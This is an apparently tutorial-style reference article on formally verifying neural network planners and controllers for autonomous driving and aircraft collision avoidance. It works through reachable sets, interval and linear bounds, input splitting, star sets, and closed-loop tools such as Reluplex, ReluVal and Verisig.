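# Formally verifying neural network planners for autonomous driving with reachable sets, partition and union

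## What has to be proved about a driving planner

Formal verification means proving, usually with a computer program, that a system meets a stated requirement in every case its model allows. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) traces its automated form to the early 1980s, when researchers began to check systems with separate, discrete states. In the 1990s others extended the idea to systems that change continuously, as a moving car does. If a neural network computes how hard the car brakes or accelerates, the requirement is that no sequence of its outputs leads to a collision. An engineer cannot establish this by reading the network, because it consists of learned numbers, not rules.

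### A left turn across traffic

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-Aware Safety-Assured Design of Hierarchical Neural Network based Planner*, study a car turning left while another drives straight toward it from the opposite direction. The turning car follows a fixed path, so its position is a single number, the distance in metres along that path, which is negative before the intersection. The two cars' paths may overlap between 4.5 m and 14 m. In one example, the oncoming car is predicted to occupy that stretch from t = 14 s to t = 16 s. At t = 6 s, the turning car is about 60 m short of the intersection and moving at about 10.5 m/s.

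If the car holds that speed, it passes the 14 m mark at about 13.1 s, less than a second before the other car arrives. If it slows a little and averages 9 m/s, it is in the middle of the overlap at 14 s. It therefore has to either keep going or slow enough to let the other car go first, because slowing only a little is dangerous.

A neural network planner is a trained network that maps the state of the car and the traffic to a behaviour, a trajectory or an acceleration. Here the inputs are the car's position and speed, the start and end of the predicted time window, and the current time; the output is an acceleration. A low-level controller has the narrower job of computing the throttle, brake and steering commands that produce a given acceleration or path. The planner's mapping is also less smooth than the controller's, because two nearly identical states can require opposite behaviours,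 as they do in this scene.

The distinction matters little for a proof, since a planner that outputs an acceleration and a controller that does the same are both functions from a state to a control input. Liu and colleagues call their planner the "system controller" when they write the general equations. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "policy" for both. The cruise-control network in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, could be called either. It takes in the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, and the distance and relative speed of the car ahead, and it outputs an acceleration command.

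Real systems have more stages than this. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) places one module before the network, which might turn sensor data into relative distances, and another after it, which keeps the output within the actuators' limits. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) writes the network's input as a measurement y = h(x) of the true state x, and notes that some systems set y = x. That simplification reduces the planner to a single function, u = κ(x), but it assumes perfect perception.

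### The closed loop and its sets

The closed loop is the planner and the vehicle taken together, with each output changing the state from which the planner computes the next. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, define it by a differential equation for the vehicle and a rule for the network:

dx/dt = f(x(t), uᵢ) for iδ ≤ t ≤ (i+1)δ, where uᵢ = κ(x(iδ)) and i = 0, 1, 2, …

The function f describes how the vehicle moves, and the control step δ is the time between network outputs. At the start of each step, the network computes a control input from the current state, and the vehicle holds that input until the next step. Liu and colleagues use a control step of 0.5 s, and the cruise-control benchmark uses 0.1 s. Huang and colleagues require f to be Lipschitz continuous in the state, which means that the difference between its values at two states is at most a fixed multiple of the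 difference between the states. Each starting state x₀ then has exactly one trajectory, φ(x₀, t).

The proof has to cover the car's motion as well as the network, because collisions depend on where a whole series of accelerations takes the car. Proving only that the network's output stays within some range of accelerations would not rule out a collision.

The proof has to begin from a starting set X₀ instead of a single state because, according to Wang and colleagues, measurement and localisation are uncertain and the system may be free to start anywhere in a region. In the left-turn example, X₀ contains every combination of a position from −60.4 to −60.3 m and a speed from 10.5 to 10.51 m/s, with the clock at 6 s.

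The unsafe set S contains the states that the car must not enter. Because the clock is one of the state variables, "both cars in the same area at the same time" becomes a plain rectangle:

S = { x : 4.5 ≤ position ≤ 14 and 14 ≤ time ≤ 16 }

A state can be unsafe even if the cars have not crashed. In the cruise-control benchmark, a state is unsafe if the distance to the car ahead is less than 10 m plus 1.4 s times the controlled car's speed, which is about 52 m at 30 m/s.

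The reachable set collects every state that the closed loop can enter. At one moment, and over a horizon from 0 to T, counted from the start, it is

R(t) = { φ(x₀, t) : x₀ ∈ X₀ } and R[0,T] = the union of R(t) over all t from 0 to T.

The closed loop is safe up to the horizon if R[0,T] ∩ S = ∅. The union must cover all times, including those between network outputs, because at 10.5 m/s the car travels more than 5 m in one control step and could enter and leave a short unsafe stretch between outputs. Althoff and colleagues use a wider definition, in which a disturbance may take any value in a given set at any time and R contains the trajectories for every such disturbance. This matters on a road because nobody knows exactly what other drivers will do.

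### Why simulation does not settle it

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) states that looking for collisions through road tests or simulations cannot cover every scenario, even for a car that may drive only under narrowly limited conditions. It cites a RAND Corporation report according to which ensuring an acceptable level of safety would take tens of billions of miles on the road.

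In the left turn, even a starting set 10 cm long and 0.01 m/s wide contains infinitely many states, and each simulation follows only one of them. Liu and colleagues simulated a planner made of a single network from a hundred, then ten thousand, then a million starting states in this set. The denser sampling found trajectories that entered the unsafe set, which proved the planner unsafe, but even a million runs without a collision would not have proved it safe.

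Samples can contribute to a proof if there is a bound on what happens between them. Suppose that any two trajectories that start within a distance d of each other stay within K·d of each other up to the horizon. If a simulated trajectory stays more than K·d away from the unsafe set, every trajectory starting within d of its starting point is also safe, and finitely many such neighbourhoods can cover X₀. Althoff and colleagues describe a family of such methods and report that they work on complex nonlinear systems. The methods are less suited to systems in which events change the dynamics, because one trajectory then branches into a tree that can grow rapidly with time.

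Testing has an advantage over proof in the realism of its models, on which Zhao and colleagues rank road tests first and formal methods last among the approaches they compare. A proof covers every state of the model, but if the real brakes are weaker than those modelled in f, its guarantee does not apply to the real car.

### Why nobody computes the exact set

For many classes of systems, it is undecidable whether the system ever reaches a given state, meaning that no algorithm can always answer the question in a finite number of steps. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows that reachability is undecidable for neural networks in closed loop, even when the vehicle model adds no dynamics of its own.

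Their proof makes the closed loop simulate a two-counter machine, a simple program with numbered lines, two counters that hold whole numbers, and instructions that add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can tell for every such program whether it ever stops. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network whose three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and whose three outputs are the same values after one instruction. Its neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z). They can test which line the program is on because, for whole numbers n and m, max(0, 1 − |n − m|) is 1 if n equals m and 0 otherwise, and |n − m| is the sum of two ReLUs. The "vehicle" only feeds the output back as the next input, so each pass through the loop carries out one instruction. The target set contains every state whose line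 number is that of the stop instruction. An algorithm that could always decide whether the loop reaches this set could therefore also decide whether any such program stops, which is impossible. The proof needs only six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state.

The theorem requires an unlimited number of steps, but a left turn takes only seconds. Althoff and colleagues point out that a finite horizon sometimes makes the problem decidable. ReLU networks can allow this because they map a polyhedron, a set with flat faces, to a finite union of polyhedra. If the vehicle model does so too, a computer can in principle work out the exact reachable set after each step. Schilling and Zimmermann call the result semi-decidability, meaning that the search will find a reachable bad state if there is one, but may otherwise run for ever.

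Exact computation is also impractical over a short horizon. Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce an output in a given set is already NP-complete for a single pass without any loop, so every known algorithm can need exponential time in the worst case. The planners of Liu and colleagues end in a tanh function, which bends flat faces into curved ones. Wang and colleagues note that the function that carries a starting state to its state at a later time often has no closed-form expression. I would therefore put less weight on the theorem than papers in the field tend to when they justify approximation, because computing time is the more immediate obstacle.

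### "Safe" and "unknown"

Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set E that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and usually contains extra states. To prove safety, they check that E ∩ S = ∅, which implies R[0,T] ∩ S = ∅ because R[0,T] ⊆ E. This method is sound, meaning it never returns "safe" when the model has an unsafe trajectory.

If E does overlap S, some real trajectory may enter the unsafe set, or the overlap may consist only of extra states that the car can never reach. The overlap alone is not enough to tell which. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017), on systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, accepts that the analysis can wrongly conclude that a system is unsafe, though it cannot wrongly conclude that one is safe. Liu and colleagues label an overlap "uncertain", and the competition tools label it "unknown".

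To report "unsafe", a tool needs an actual trajectory into S, and an ordinary simulation is not quite enough to establish one because it carries numerical error. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs. If one of them violates the requirement, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed sets, and only then counts the requirement as falsified (Sasaki et al.). In the 2026 competition, CORA verified 14 of 23 problem instances (one of them for a reduced starting set), falsified 7 and left 2 unknown. One of the unknown instances was a spacecraft docking manoeuvre in which the simulated runs looked stable but the computed set exploded in size over time.

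Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A tool that always returned "unknown" would be sound, and so would one that took the whole state space as E. Better methods add fewer extra states and take less time.

### One control step by hand

The left-turn example shows where the extra states come from. Suppose that a verifier knows nothing about the network except that its acceleration a lies somewhere between −1 and 1 m/s². (This range is an assumption for illustration, and the arithmetic is this reference's own, not that of Liu and colleagues.) Over one control step of 0.5 s with constant acceleration,

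new position = position + 0.5 · speed + 0.125 · a

new speed = speed + 0.5 · a

Both expressions increase with each of their terms, so the smallest values give the lower bounds and the largest values give the upper bounds. The lowest new position is −60.4 + 5.25 − 0.125 = −55.275 m, and the highest is −60.3 + 5.255 + 0.125 = −54.92 m.

| | At 6 s | Width | At 6.5 s | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
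| Position (m) | −60.4 to −60.3 | 0.1 | −55.275 to −54.92 | 0.355 |
| Speed (m/s) | 10.5 to 10.51 | 0.01 | 10.0 to 11.01 | 1.01 |

After half a second the speed interval is 1.01 m/s wide, about a hundred times wider than before. The acceleration range accounts for 1.0 m/s of that width, because the network's output has not been bounded more tightly. If the verifier could prove that the output on this starting set always lies between, for example, 0.20 and 0.22 m/s², the new speed would lie between 10.6 and 10.62 m/s, only twice as wide as the initial interval.

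The box in the table introduces a second error because it drops the connection between position and speed. A better bound on the network would shrink this error but not remove it. A car that ends the step at 10.0 m/s has braked at the limit throughout, so its position must lie between −55.275 and −55.175 m. Although each interval is exact by itself, the box also pairs 10.0 m/s with −54.92 m, which no trajectory produces. The next step starts from the whole box, including these impossible states, so such errors can build up over a longer manoeuvre.

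### Enclose, split, join

The methods developed since 2017 rest on three operations. The first, enclosure, computes a set that contains all outputs of the network for a given set of states, and then a set that contains all states of the vehicle during the next control step. Wang and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a loop that encloses the network's output, encloses the vehicle's motion, and starts the next step from the set reached at the end of the current one, until it reaches the horizon.

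Splitting means dividing a set of states into small boxes, or cells, and following each one separately. Smaller cells help mainly because they allow tighter bounds on the network. In the calculation above, halving the speed interval while leaving the acceleration range at [−1, 1] would narrow the new speed interval only from 1.01 to 1.005 m/s. Althoff and colleagues note that splitting the initial states and using shorter time steps can in principle make the approximation arbitrarily precise. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of uncertain variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten pieces gives 100 cells when only position and speed vary, as in this example, and 100,000 when all five variables do.

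Joining means taking the union of the results. If the cells C₁, …, Cₘ together cover X₀, every starting state lies in at least one of them, so the union of their enclosures E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eₘ contains the whole reachable set and the proof remains sound. A tool can keep these pieces separate, but their number may then grow with every further split. It can instead wrap them in one larger box, which takes less computation to carry forward but adds back some of the states that the splitting had removed.

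## Splitting a network's inputs to bound its output, 2017–2018

In the hand calculation for the left turn, nearly all the new uncertainty about the car's speed came from the network's output, which was known only to lie between −1 and 1 m/s². The first methods addressed only this part of the problem. They take a trained network and a box of inputs and bound the network's possible outputs, without modeling the vehicle.

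### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Much of this work uses the same benchmark, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises the aircraft to turn or to keep its course. Its developers stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Because certified avionics may not have that much memory, they tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total.

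Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex*. Property 3, for example, requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying toward the aircraft. For each property, the Reluplex program searches for an input that violates it. If the search ends without finding one, the property holds for every input in the stated region.

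A ReLU has two linear cases, one on each side of zero, so trying every combination of cases for n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ linear problems. Reluplex delays this splitting by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure that solves linear constraints by repeatedly adjusting variables that are out of bounds. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as two variables, whose values may violate the ReLU until the program corrects them. It splits the problem into a ReLU's two cases only after correcting that ReLU five times.

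Katz and colleagues' worked example uses a very small network, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes the absolute value of x. The program searches for an input between 0 and 1 that produces an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0. The output is too small, so the program raises it to 0.5, which also raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5. That ReLU's input is still 0, which contradicts its output, so the program sets the input to 0.5 as well. This makes x equal to 0.5 and the second ReLU's input equal to −0.5. The second ReLU's output is still 0, which is correct for a negative input, so every constraint holds and the search ends without a split.

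Checking the ten properties on the real networks involved 171 property-network pairs. Reluplex proved the property for 130 pairs, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on 5. Property 4, which concerns a slower aircraft straight ahead, took about five minutes per network on average, while property 6 took 50 hours on a single network. Reluplex timed out on property 7, which covers almost every position and heading of the intruder. On eight simpler queries with a limit of four hours each, the best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

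Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violate property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slow intruder. The developers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so the fault lay in the requirement. The remaining counterexample, to property 8, confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that simulations had already shown.

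Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues state that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness. The properties also concern only a single piece of advice, and Katz and colleagues leave proving that an aircraft following the advice avoids the intruder to later work.

### Why a single pass is hard

Katz and colleagues also gave the proof of NP-completeness for a single pass through a ReLU network. They translate a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables (or their negations) by "or", and the task is to find values that make every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

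1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 if at least one of the three entries is 1, and 0 if none is. The sum over n clauses reaches n only if every clause is true. A fast method for deciding whether a network can output n would therefore be a fast method for 3-SAT.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two gaps in this proof. The first is in how it forces the real-valued inputs to be close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and require a result between 0 and ε, but x = 0.5 gives 0 and so passes. The second is in the argument that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, which requires a limit on how many digits the solution has.

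Sälzer and Lange repaired both gaps, so the theorem stands. To repair the second, they guess which of its two cases applies to each ReLU, instead of guessing an input. This leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The problem is already hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, but it becomes polynomial if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. The ReLUs therefore make an exact answer hard to compute, whereas the work of splitting the input box depends mainly on the number of inputs.

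### Intervals and what they lose

Katz and colleagues noticed that once Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds on the variables often settled all the others. Bounds can also prove a property by themselves, without a solver. The simplest kind is an interval for each neuron. If a neuron computes z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, then

lower bound of z = b + (sum of wᵢlᵢ over positive wᵢ) + (sum of wᵢuᵢ over negative wᵢ)

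and the upper bound swaps lᵢ and uᵢ. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The verifier repeats these two steps for each layer until it reaches the output.

For f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, each ReLU's output lies in [0, 1], so adding the two intervals gives [0, 2]. The true range is [0, 1]. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 in the first ReLU and −1 in the second. The interval sum includes this impossible case because the intervals don't record that both ReLUs depend on the same x.

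Splitting the input at zero removes the error. On [−1, 0] the first ReLU is always 0 and the second lies in [0, 1], so the sum lies in [0, 1]. The ReLUs swap roles on [0, 1], where the sum has the same bound, so the union is exactly [0, 1]. A cut at 0.5 leaves some error because the left cell [−1, 0.5] still contains the point where both ReLUs switch. The bound on that cell is [0, 1.5], which makes the union too large.

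When a network has several inputs, which one is split also matters. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, give an example with two inputs, x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, both always positive, and the output is their difference. The output must not exceed 20. Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], which fails to prove this, although the output equals x + 2y and never exceeds 16. Splitting y at 3 and taking the union of the two results gives [2, 20], which proves the requirement. Splitting x at 5 takes the same amount of work but gives [1, 21], which does not prove it.

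### Linear bounds

A verifier can avoid some of this splitting by carrying linear functions of the input through the network instead of intervals. Suppose that a ReLU's input z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u. The graph of the ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises with slope 1. Because it bends upward, it lies on or below the straight line that joins its two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u). It also lies on or above any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1. Therefore

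αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU is linear on the whole interval and needs no approximation.

In the small network, both ReLUs have inputs in [−1, 1], so the upper lines are

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2.

Adding the two upper bounds gives f(x) ≤ 1. The x terms cancel, which they do not in interval arithmetic, so the upper bound is exact without a split. For the lower bound, using the same α in both neurons gives αx − αx = 0, which is also exact. Using α = 1 in the first neuron and α = 0 in the second gives f(x) ≥ x, so the lower bound is −1, which is worse than the interval bound of 0.

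Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how this works in a deep network. The verifier starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. For an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is a linear function of the values going into those ReLUs. These values are weighted sums of the layer before, so the verifier substitutes them and continues backward until only the network's inputs remain. A linear function over a box reaches its largest value at a corner, which can be found from the signs of the function's coefficients.

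Each step needs an interval [l, u] for every neuron, which the verifier can find by running the same procedure on the part of the network leading up to that neuron. According to Li and colleagues, one backward run takes about as long as computing a gradient.

Linear bounds still contain an error wherever a ReLU can switch. At z = 0, the gap between the upper line and the true value is −lu/(u − l), which equals 0.5 on [−1, 1] and 0.05 on [−0.1, 0.1]. Later layers combine these gaps. Smaller cells shrink them, and a ReLU whose input stays on one side of zero throughout the cell has no gap.

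### Cutting the whole input set into cells

Xiang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models*, made splitting into a complete procedure:

1. Enclose the input set in a box.
2. Cut axis i of the box into Mᵢ equal segments. Every combination of one segment per axis is a cell.
3. Discard the cells that do not touch the input set.
4. For each remaining cell, bound the first layer's outputs, use these bounds as the inputs of the second layer, and continue to the last layer.
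5. Take the union of the output sets of all cells.

Because the cells cover the input set, the union contains every possible output. The method requires only that the activation function h never decreases, so that an interval [l, u] becomes [h(l), h(u)]. Tanh, the logistic function and ReLU all meet this condition, so the method would also apply to the left-turn planners of Liu and colleagues. Xiang and colleagues had in mind networks that predict the next state of a physical system, and they feed each output set back in as the next input set. Later work on closed loops used the same idea with a separate vehicle model.

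The union can hide a loose bound on a single cell. In the small network, three equal cells on [−1, 1] have the interval bounds [1/3, 1], [0, 2/3] and [1/3, 1], whose union is exactly [0, 1]. But the middle bound is twice as wide as the true range of its cell, [0, 1/3]. The extra width is harmless if only the overall range matters, but not if the verifier goes on to follow each cell separately.

Uniform cells are simple to process, but their number quickly becomes too large. Dividing each of n axes into k segments gives kⁿ cells, so in five dimensions, halving the cell width by going from ten segments per axis to twenty raises the count from 100,000 to 3.2 million. If bounding one cell took a millisecond, the total time would rise from under two minutes to almost an hour.

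Wang, Pei and colleagues prove that if a verifier cuts every input interval into N equal pieces, the excess width of the output interval is at most 2L·w/N, where w is the width of the input box and L is a Lipschitz constant of the interval calculation, the largest factor by which it can magnify a width. The error bound is therefore inversely proportional to N. However, their printed formula joins only the N boxes in which every input takes the piece with the same number. Covering the whole input set requires all Nⁿ combinations, where n is the number of inputs, so halving the error bound with five inputs requires 32 times as many boxes.

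### ReluVal: split only where the bound fails

Most of those cells are unnecessary if the property holds by a wide margin over most of the input set. ReluVal, a tool by Wang, Pei and colleagues, starts with the whole box and splits it only when necessary. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes ReluVal as combining a symbolic bound on the output with a search that keeps refining the input intervals.

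To bound the output, ReluVal stores a lower and an upper linear expression for each neuron. In the example with x and y, it carries 2x + 3y and x + y through the ReLUs unchanged, subtracts them to get x + 2y, and computes the exact range [6, 16] without a split. When a ReLU can switch within the box, ReluVal replaces that neuron's expressions with numbers, using 0 as the lower bound and the largest possible value as the upper bound. This happens in both neurons of f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so ReluVal first computes [0, 2], the same range as plain intervals give, whereas the sloping upper line would have given an upper bound of 1. Bisecting the input once at zero then makes ReluVal's range exact.

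If the bound proves the property, the box is finished. If not, ReluVal evaluates the network at a sample point, by default the middle of the box, and reports a counterexample if that point violates the property. Otherwise it cuts the box in half along one axis and repeats on both halves, until it has decided every box or reaches a preset limit. To choose the axis, it bounds the gradient of the output with respect to each input, multiplies that bound by the width of the input's interval, and picks the input with the largest product. In the example, the output x + 2y changes by at most 2 across the range of x and at most 8 across the range of y, so ReluVal cuts along y, the cut that proved the requirement. Where the output only rises or only falls with some input, ReluVal replaces that input's interval with its two end points and does not need to split it.

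Compared with plain intervals, the symbolic expressions reduced the average number of successive bisections by about half and the running time by 99.99%. Bisecting every box d times in succession makes 2ᵈ boxes, so halving d reduces the number of boxes to its square root.

Wang, Pei and colleagues ran ReluVal and Reluplex on the original ten ACAS Xu properties and five new ones. Some of the results were:

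| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 123 h (timeouts) | 4.1 h | over 30 |
| 2 | 34 | 34.3 h | 32.6 h | 1 |
| 4 | 42 | 3.9 h | 7.4 min | 32 |
| 6 | 1 | 61.2 h | 47 s | 4,729 |
| 7 | 1 | over 24 h (timeout) | 2.6 h | over 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 32.3 h | 4.3 h | 7 |

ReluVal's reported average speedup over Reluplex is 200 times. This average is a poor guide to any single property, since the speedups range from 1 to 24,580 times, with a median of 107. Across all fifteen properties, Reluplex took at least 420 hours in total and ReluVal took 49, a factor of about 8.5. Some of the gain comes from hardware, because independent boxes can run on separate processor cores, while a solver's search is hard to divide this way.

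ReluVal also rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which protects its proofs from the rounding errors that Reluplex cannot exclude. Wang, Pei and colleagues left two networks out of the comparison for property 2 because Reluplex had reported false counterexamples for them, caused by rounding errors.

When a property fails, checking each box separately shows where it fails. In one test, only the distance to the intruder varied, from 400 to 10,000 feet, and the network was supposed to advise "strong right". ReluVal split this range into 262,144 pieces and proved that no violation occurs below about 6,402 feet. A designer could use this result to restrict the network to the safe part of the range.

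The ACAS Xu networks suit this method because they have only five inputs. Wang, Pei and colleagues also tested a network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. They proved that its answer stayed the same for 956 of 1,000 images when every pixel could change by 1 unit, and for 721 when every pixel could change by 2 units. The number dropped quickly as the permitted change grew further. Bisecting every input cannot solve this problem, because cutting each of the 784 axes once makes about 10²³⁶ cells.

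Li and colleagues describe the same loop in a current verifier that uses linear bounds instead of ReluVal's expressions. The verifier picks the axis to split by finding the largest product of the linear bound's coefficient and the cell's width, and it bounds tens of thousands of cells at once on a graphics processor. Recent tools for closed-loop systems apply this branch and bound across several time steps.

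### Exact output sets and star sets

A different way to avoid the error is to represent the output set exactly. Because a ReLU network turns a polytope (a bounded polyhedron) into finitely many polytopes, a verifier can carry the pieces from layer to layer and check each one against the unsafe outputs. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, store each piece as a star set, or star:

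{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Cα ≤ d }

Here c is a centre point, the vectors vᵢ are directions, and the linear constraints Cα ≤ d limit how far the set extends along them. Multiplying by a layer's weights changes c and the vectors but not the constraints. The same operation takes a lot of computation for a polytope stored by its faces, and Tran and colleagues report that their method ran more than 70 times faster than an earlier one that used such polytopes.

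At each ReLU whose input can have either sign, the algorithm cuts the star in two. It leaves the part where the input is positive unchanged and sets that coordinate to 0 in the other part. In the small network, the input interval [−1, 1] becomes a line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1) in the plane of the two neurons' inputs. The first ReLU cuts this segment at the origin. The second ReLU needs no cut, because its input already has a fixed sign on each half. This leaves two segments along the axes, and on each one the sum of the coordinates ranges over exactly [0, 1].

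In the worst case every ReLU cuts every star, so N neurons produce 2ᴺ stars. For the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The actual number is usually much smaller, as in the example, because one cut often determines the sign of other neurons. Running on several processor cores, the exact algorithm was on average about 19 times faster than Reluplex on the ACAS Xu properties. It also returns the complete set of inputs that violate a property instead of a single counterexample.

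To keep the number of stars from growing, Tran and colleagues also give an over-approximation that uses only one. For each undecided ReLU it adds a new variable y with three constraints, y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which together form the triangle around the ReLU's graph. The star keeps both lower bounds on y, whereas linear bound propagation uses a single lower line, so on the small network the star gives [0, 1] without any choice of α. The drawback is that the linear program grows with every undecided neuron. This version was on average 118 times faster than Reluplex, and it proved many ACAS Xu properties that two less computationally demanding over-approximations could not, though Tran and colleagues used their own reimplementations of those two.

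The number of exact star sets grows with the number of neurons that can switch on or off, while the number of input cells grows with the number of inputs. The left-turn planner has only five inputs, like an ACAS Xu network, which favours splitting the inputs. Its final tanh also favours splitting, because exact star sets need flat faces and tanh curves them, whereas bounding the output cell by cell only requires an activation function that never decreases.

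## Following network and vehicle together through time, 2018–2021

The obvious way to verify the closed loop is to alternate one of these network verifiers with an existing reachability tool for the vehicle, one control step at a time. This is sound, but the error can grow at every step even if each tool is exact on its own.

### Why separate bounds fail

Suppose that x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and that in each step a network moves the car back by half that distance:

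x′ = x + u, where u = −0.5x and x starts between −1 and 1.

Here x′ is the state after one step. Since x′ = 0.5x, the true set halves every time.

A verifier that bounds the network alone computes the exact range of u, [−0.5, 0.5]. It then adds this interval to [−1, 1] and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. The value 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 0.5, but at x = 1 the network outputs −0.5. In the next step the verifier computes a range of [−0.75, 0.75] for u, and the interval again grows by a factor of 1.5.

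| Steps | True half-width | Half-width from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 58 |

A better network verifier cannot reduce the error, because the bound on u is already exact for the given input interval. Splitting the starting interval gives tighter bounds, but each cell's width still grows by 1.5 per step. The whole error comes from ignoring that u is always negative when x is positive.

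### Range enclosures and functional enclosures

The interval [−0.5, 0.5] is a range enclosure, a set that contains every output but doesn't record which input produced it. A functional enclosure keeps that record by bounding the output with a simple function of the state plus an error interval. If a tool can show that u lies in −0.5x + [−0.01, 0.01], the x terms combine and x′ lies in 0.5x + [−0.01, 0.01].

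Over several steps, tools usually write both x and u as functions of the starting state x₀. The terms in x₀ cancel correctly, but the error intervals do not. If x has an error interval I, then u has the error −0.5I plus its own ±0.01, and interval addition treats the errors in x and u as unrelated. The existing error is therefore still multiplied by 1.5 at each step, though it starts much smaller. After ten steps it is about 1.13, compared with 58 for the range enclosure. If the tool also tracked how the errors in x and u are related, the total would be about 0.02.

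Wang and colleagues sort the tools for closed loops by this distinction. Range enclosures let a developer reuse well-engineered programs for the network and the vehicle, and the combination is sound if both programs are. They often work well on simple problems but accumulate error when the vehicle's dynamics are nonlinear or the starting set is large. Functional enclosures can handle longer horizons and larger sets, but computing with polynomials in many variables is slow.

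Huang and colleagues compared interval bounds with a functional enclosure on a system with two state variables and a network that mixes ReLU and tanh neurons. The starting set was a box with sides of 0.1. With interval bounds on the network, the computed set diverged within 25 control steps. With the functional enclosure, it stayed narrow enough to prove that every trajectory was in the target set after 35 steps.

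### Verisig turns the network into differential equations

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, avoided separate bounds by turning the network into the same kind of model as the vehicle. Their method uses a property of the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose slope at any point is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Let g(t) = σ(tz), where t is an artificial time that runs from 0 to 1. Then

g(0) = 0.5, dg/dt = z · g(1 − g), and g(1) = σ(z).

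A neuron's output is therefore the value g reaches after one unit of artificial time. For z = 2, g rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Each layer becomes one mode of a hybrid system, in which g changes for all the layer's neurons at once. The system then jumps to the next mode, where it computes the new weighted sums and resets every g to 0.5. A network with N neurons per layer needs 2N variables, N for the values g and N for the weighted sums z. Tanh works the same way, except that g starts at 0 and has slope 1 − tanh². A ReLU has a corner at zero and no such equation, so Verisig does not support it.

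This translation is exact, so the error comes from Flow*, an existing tool for hybrid systems, which encloses the combined motion of the network and vehicle using polynomials and error intervals.

In the Mountain Car benchmark, an underpowered car must first back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the other. It receives 100 points at the top and loses points for strong acceleration. The network controlling it has two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove that the car reaches the top with a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. The network behaves very differently at the two ends of this range, so the error became too large when they treated the whole range as a single set. They cut it into 13 intervals, between 0.005 and 0.03 wide, and proved the property on 12 of them in about three hours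 of total computing time. The proof failed on [−0.6, −0.59], where they found a real counterexample. A car starting at −0.6 earns only 88. They suggest training the network further with starts from that interval.

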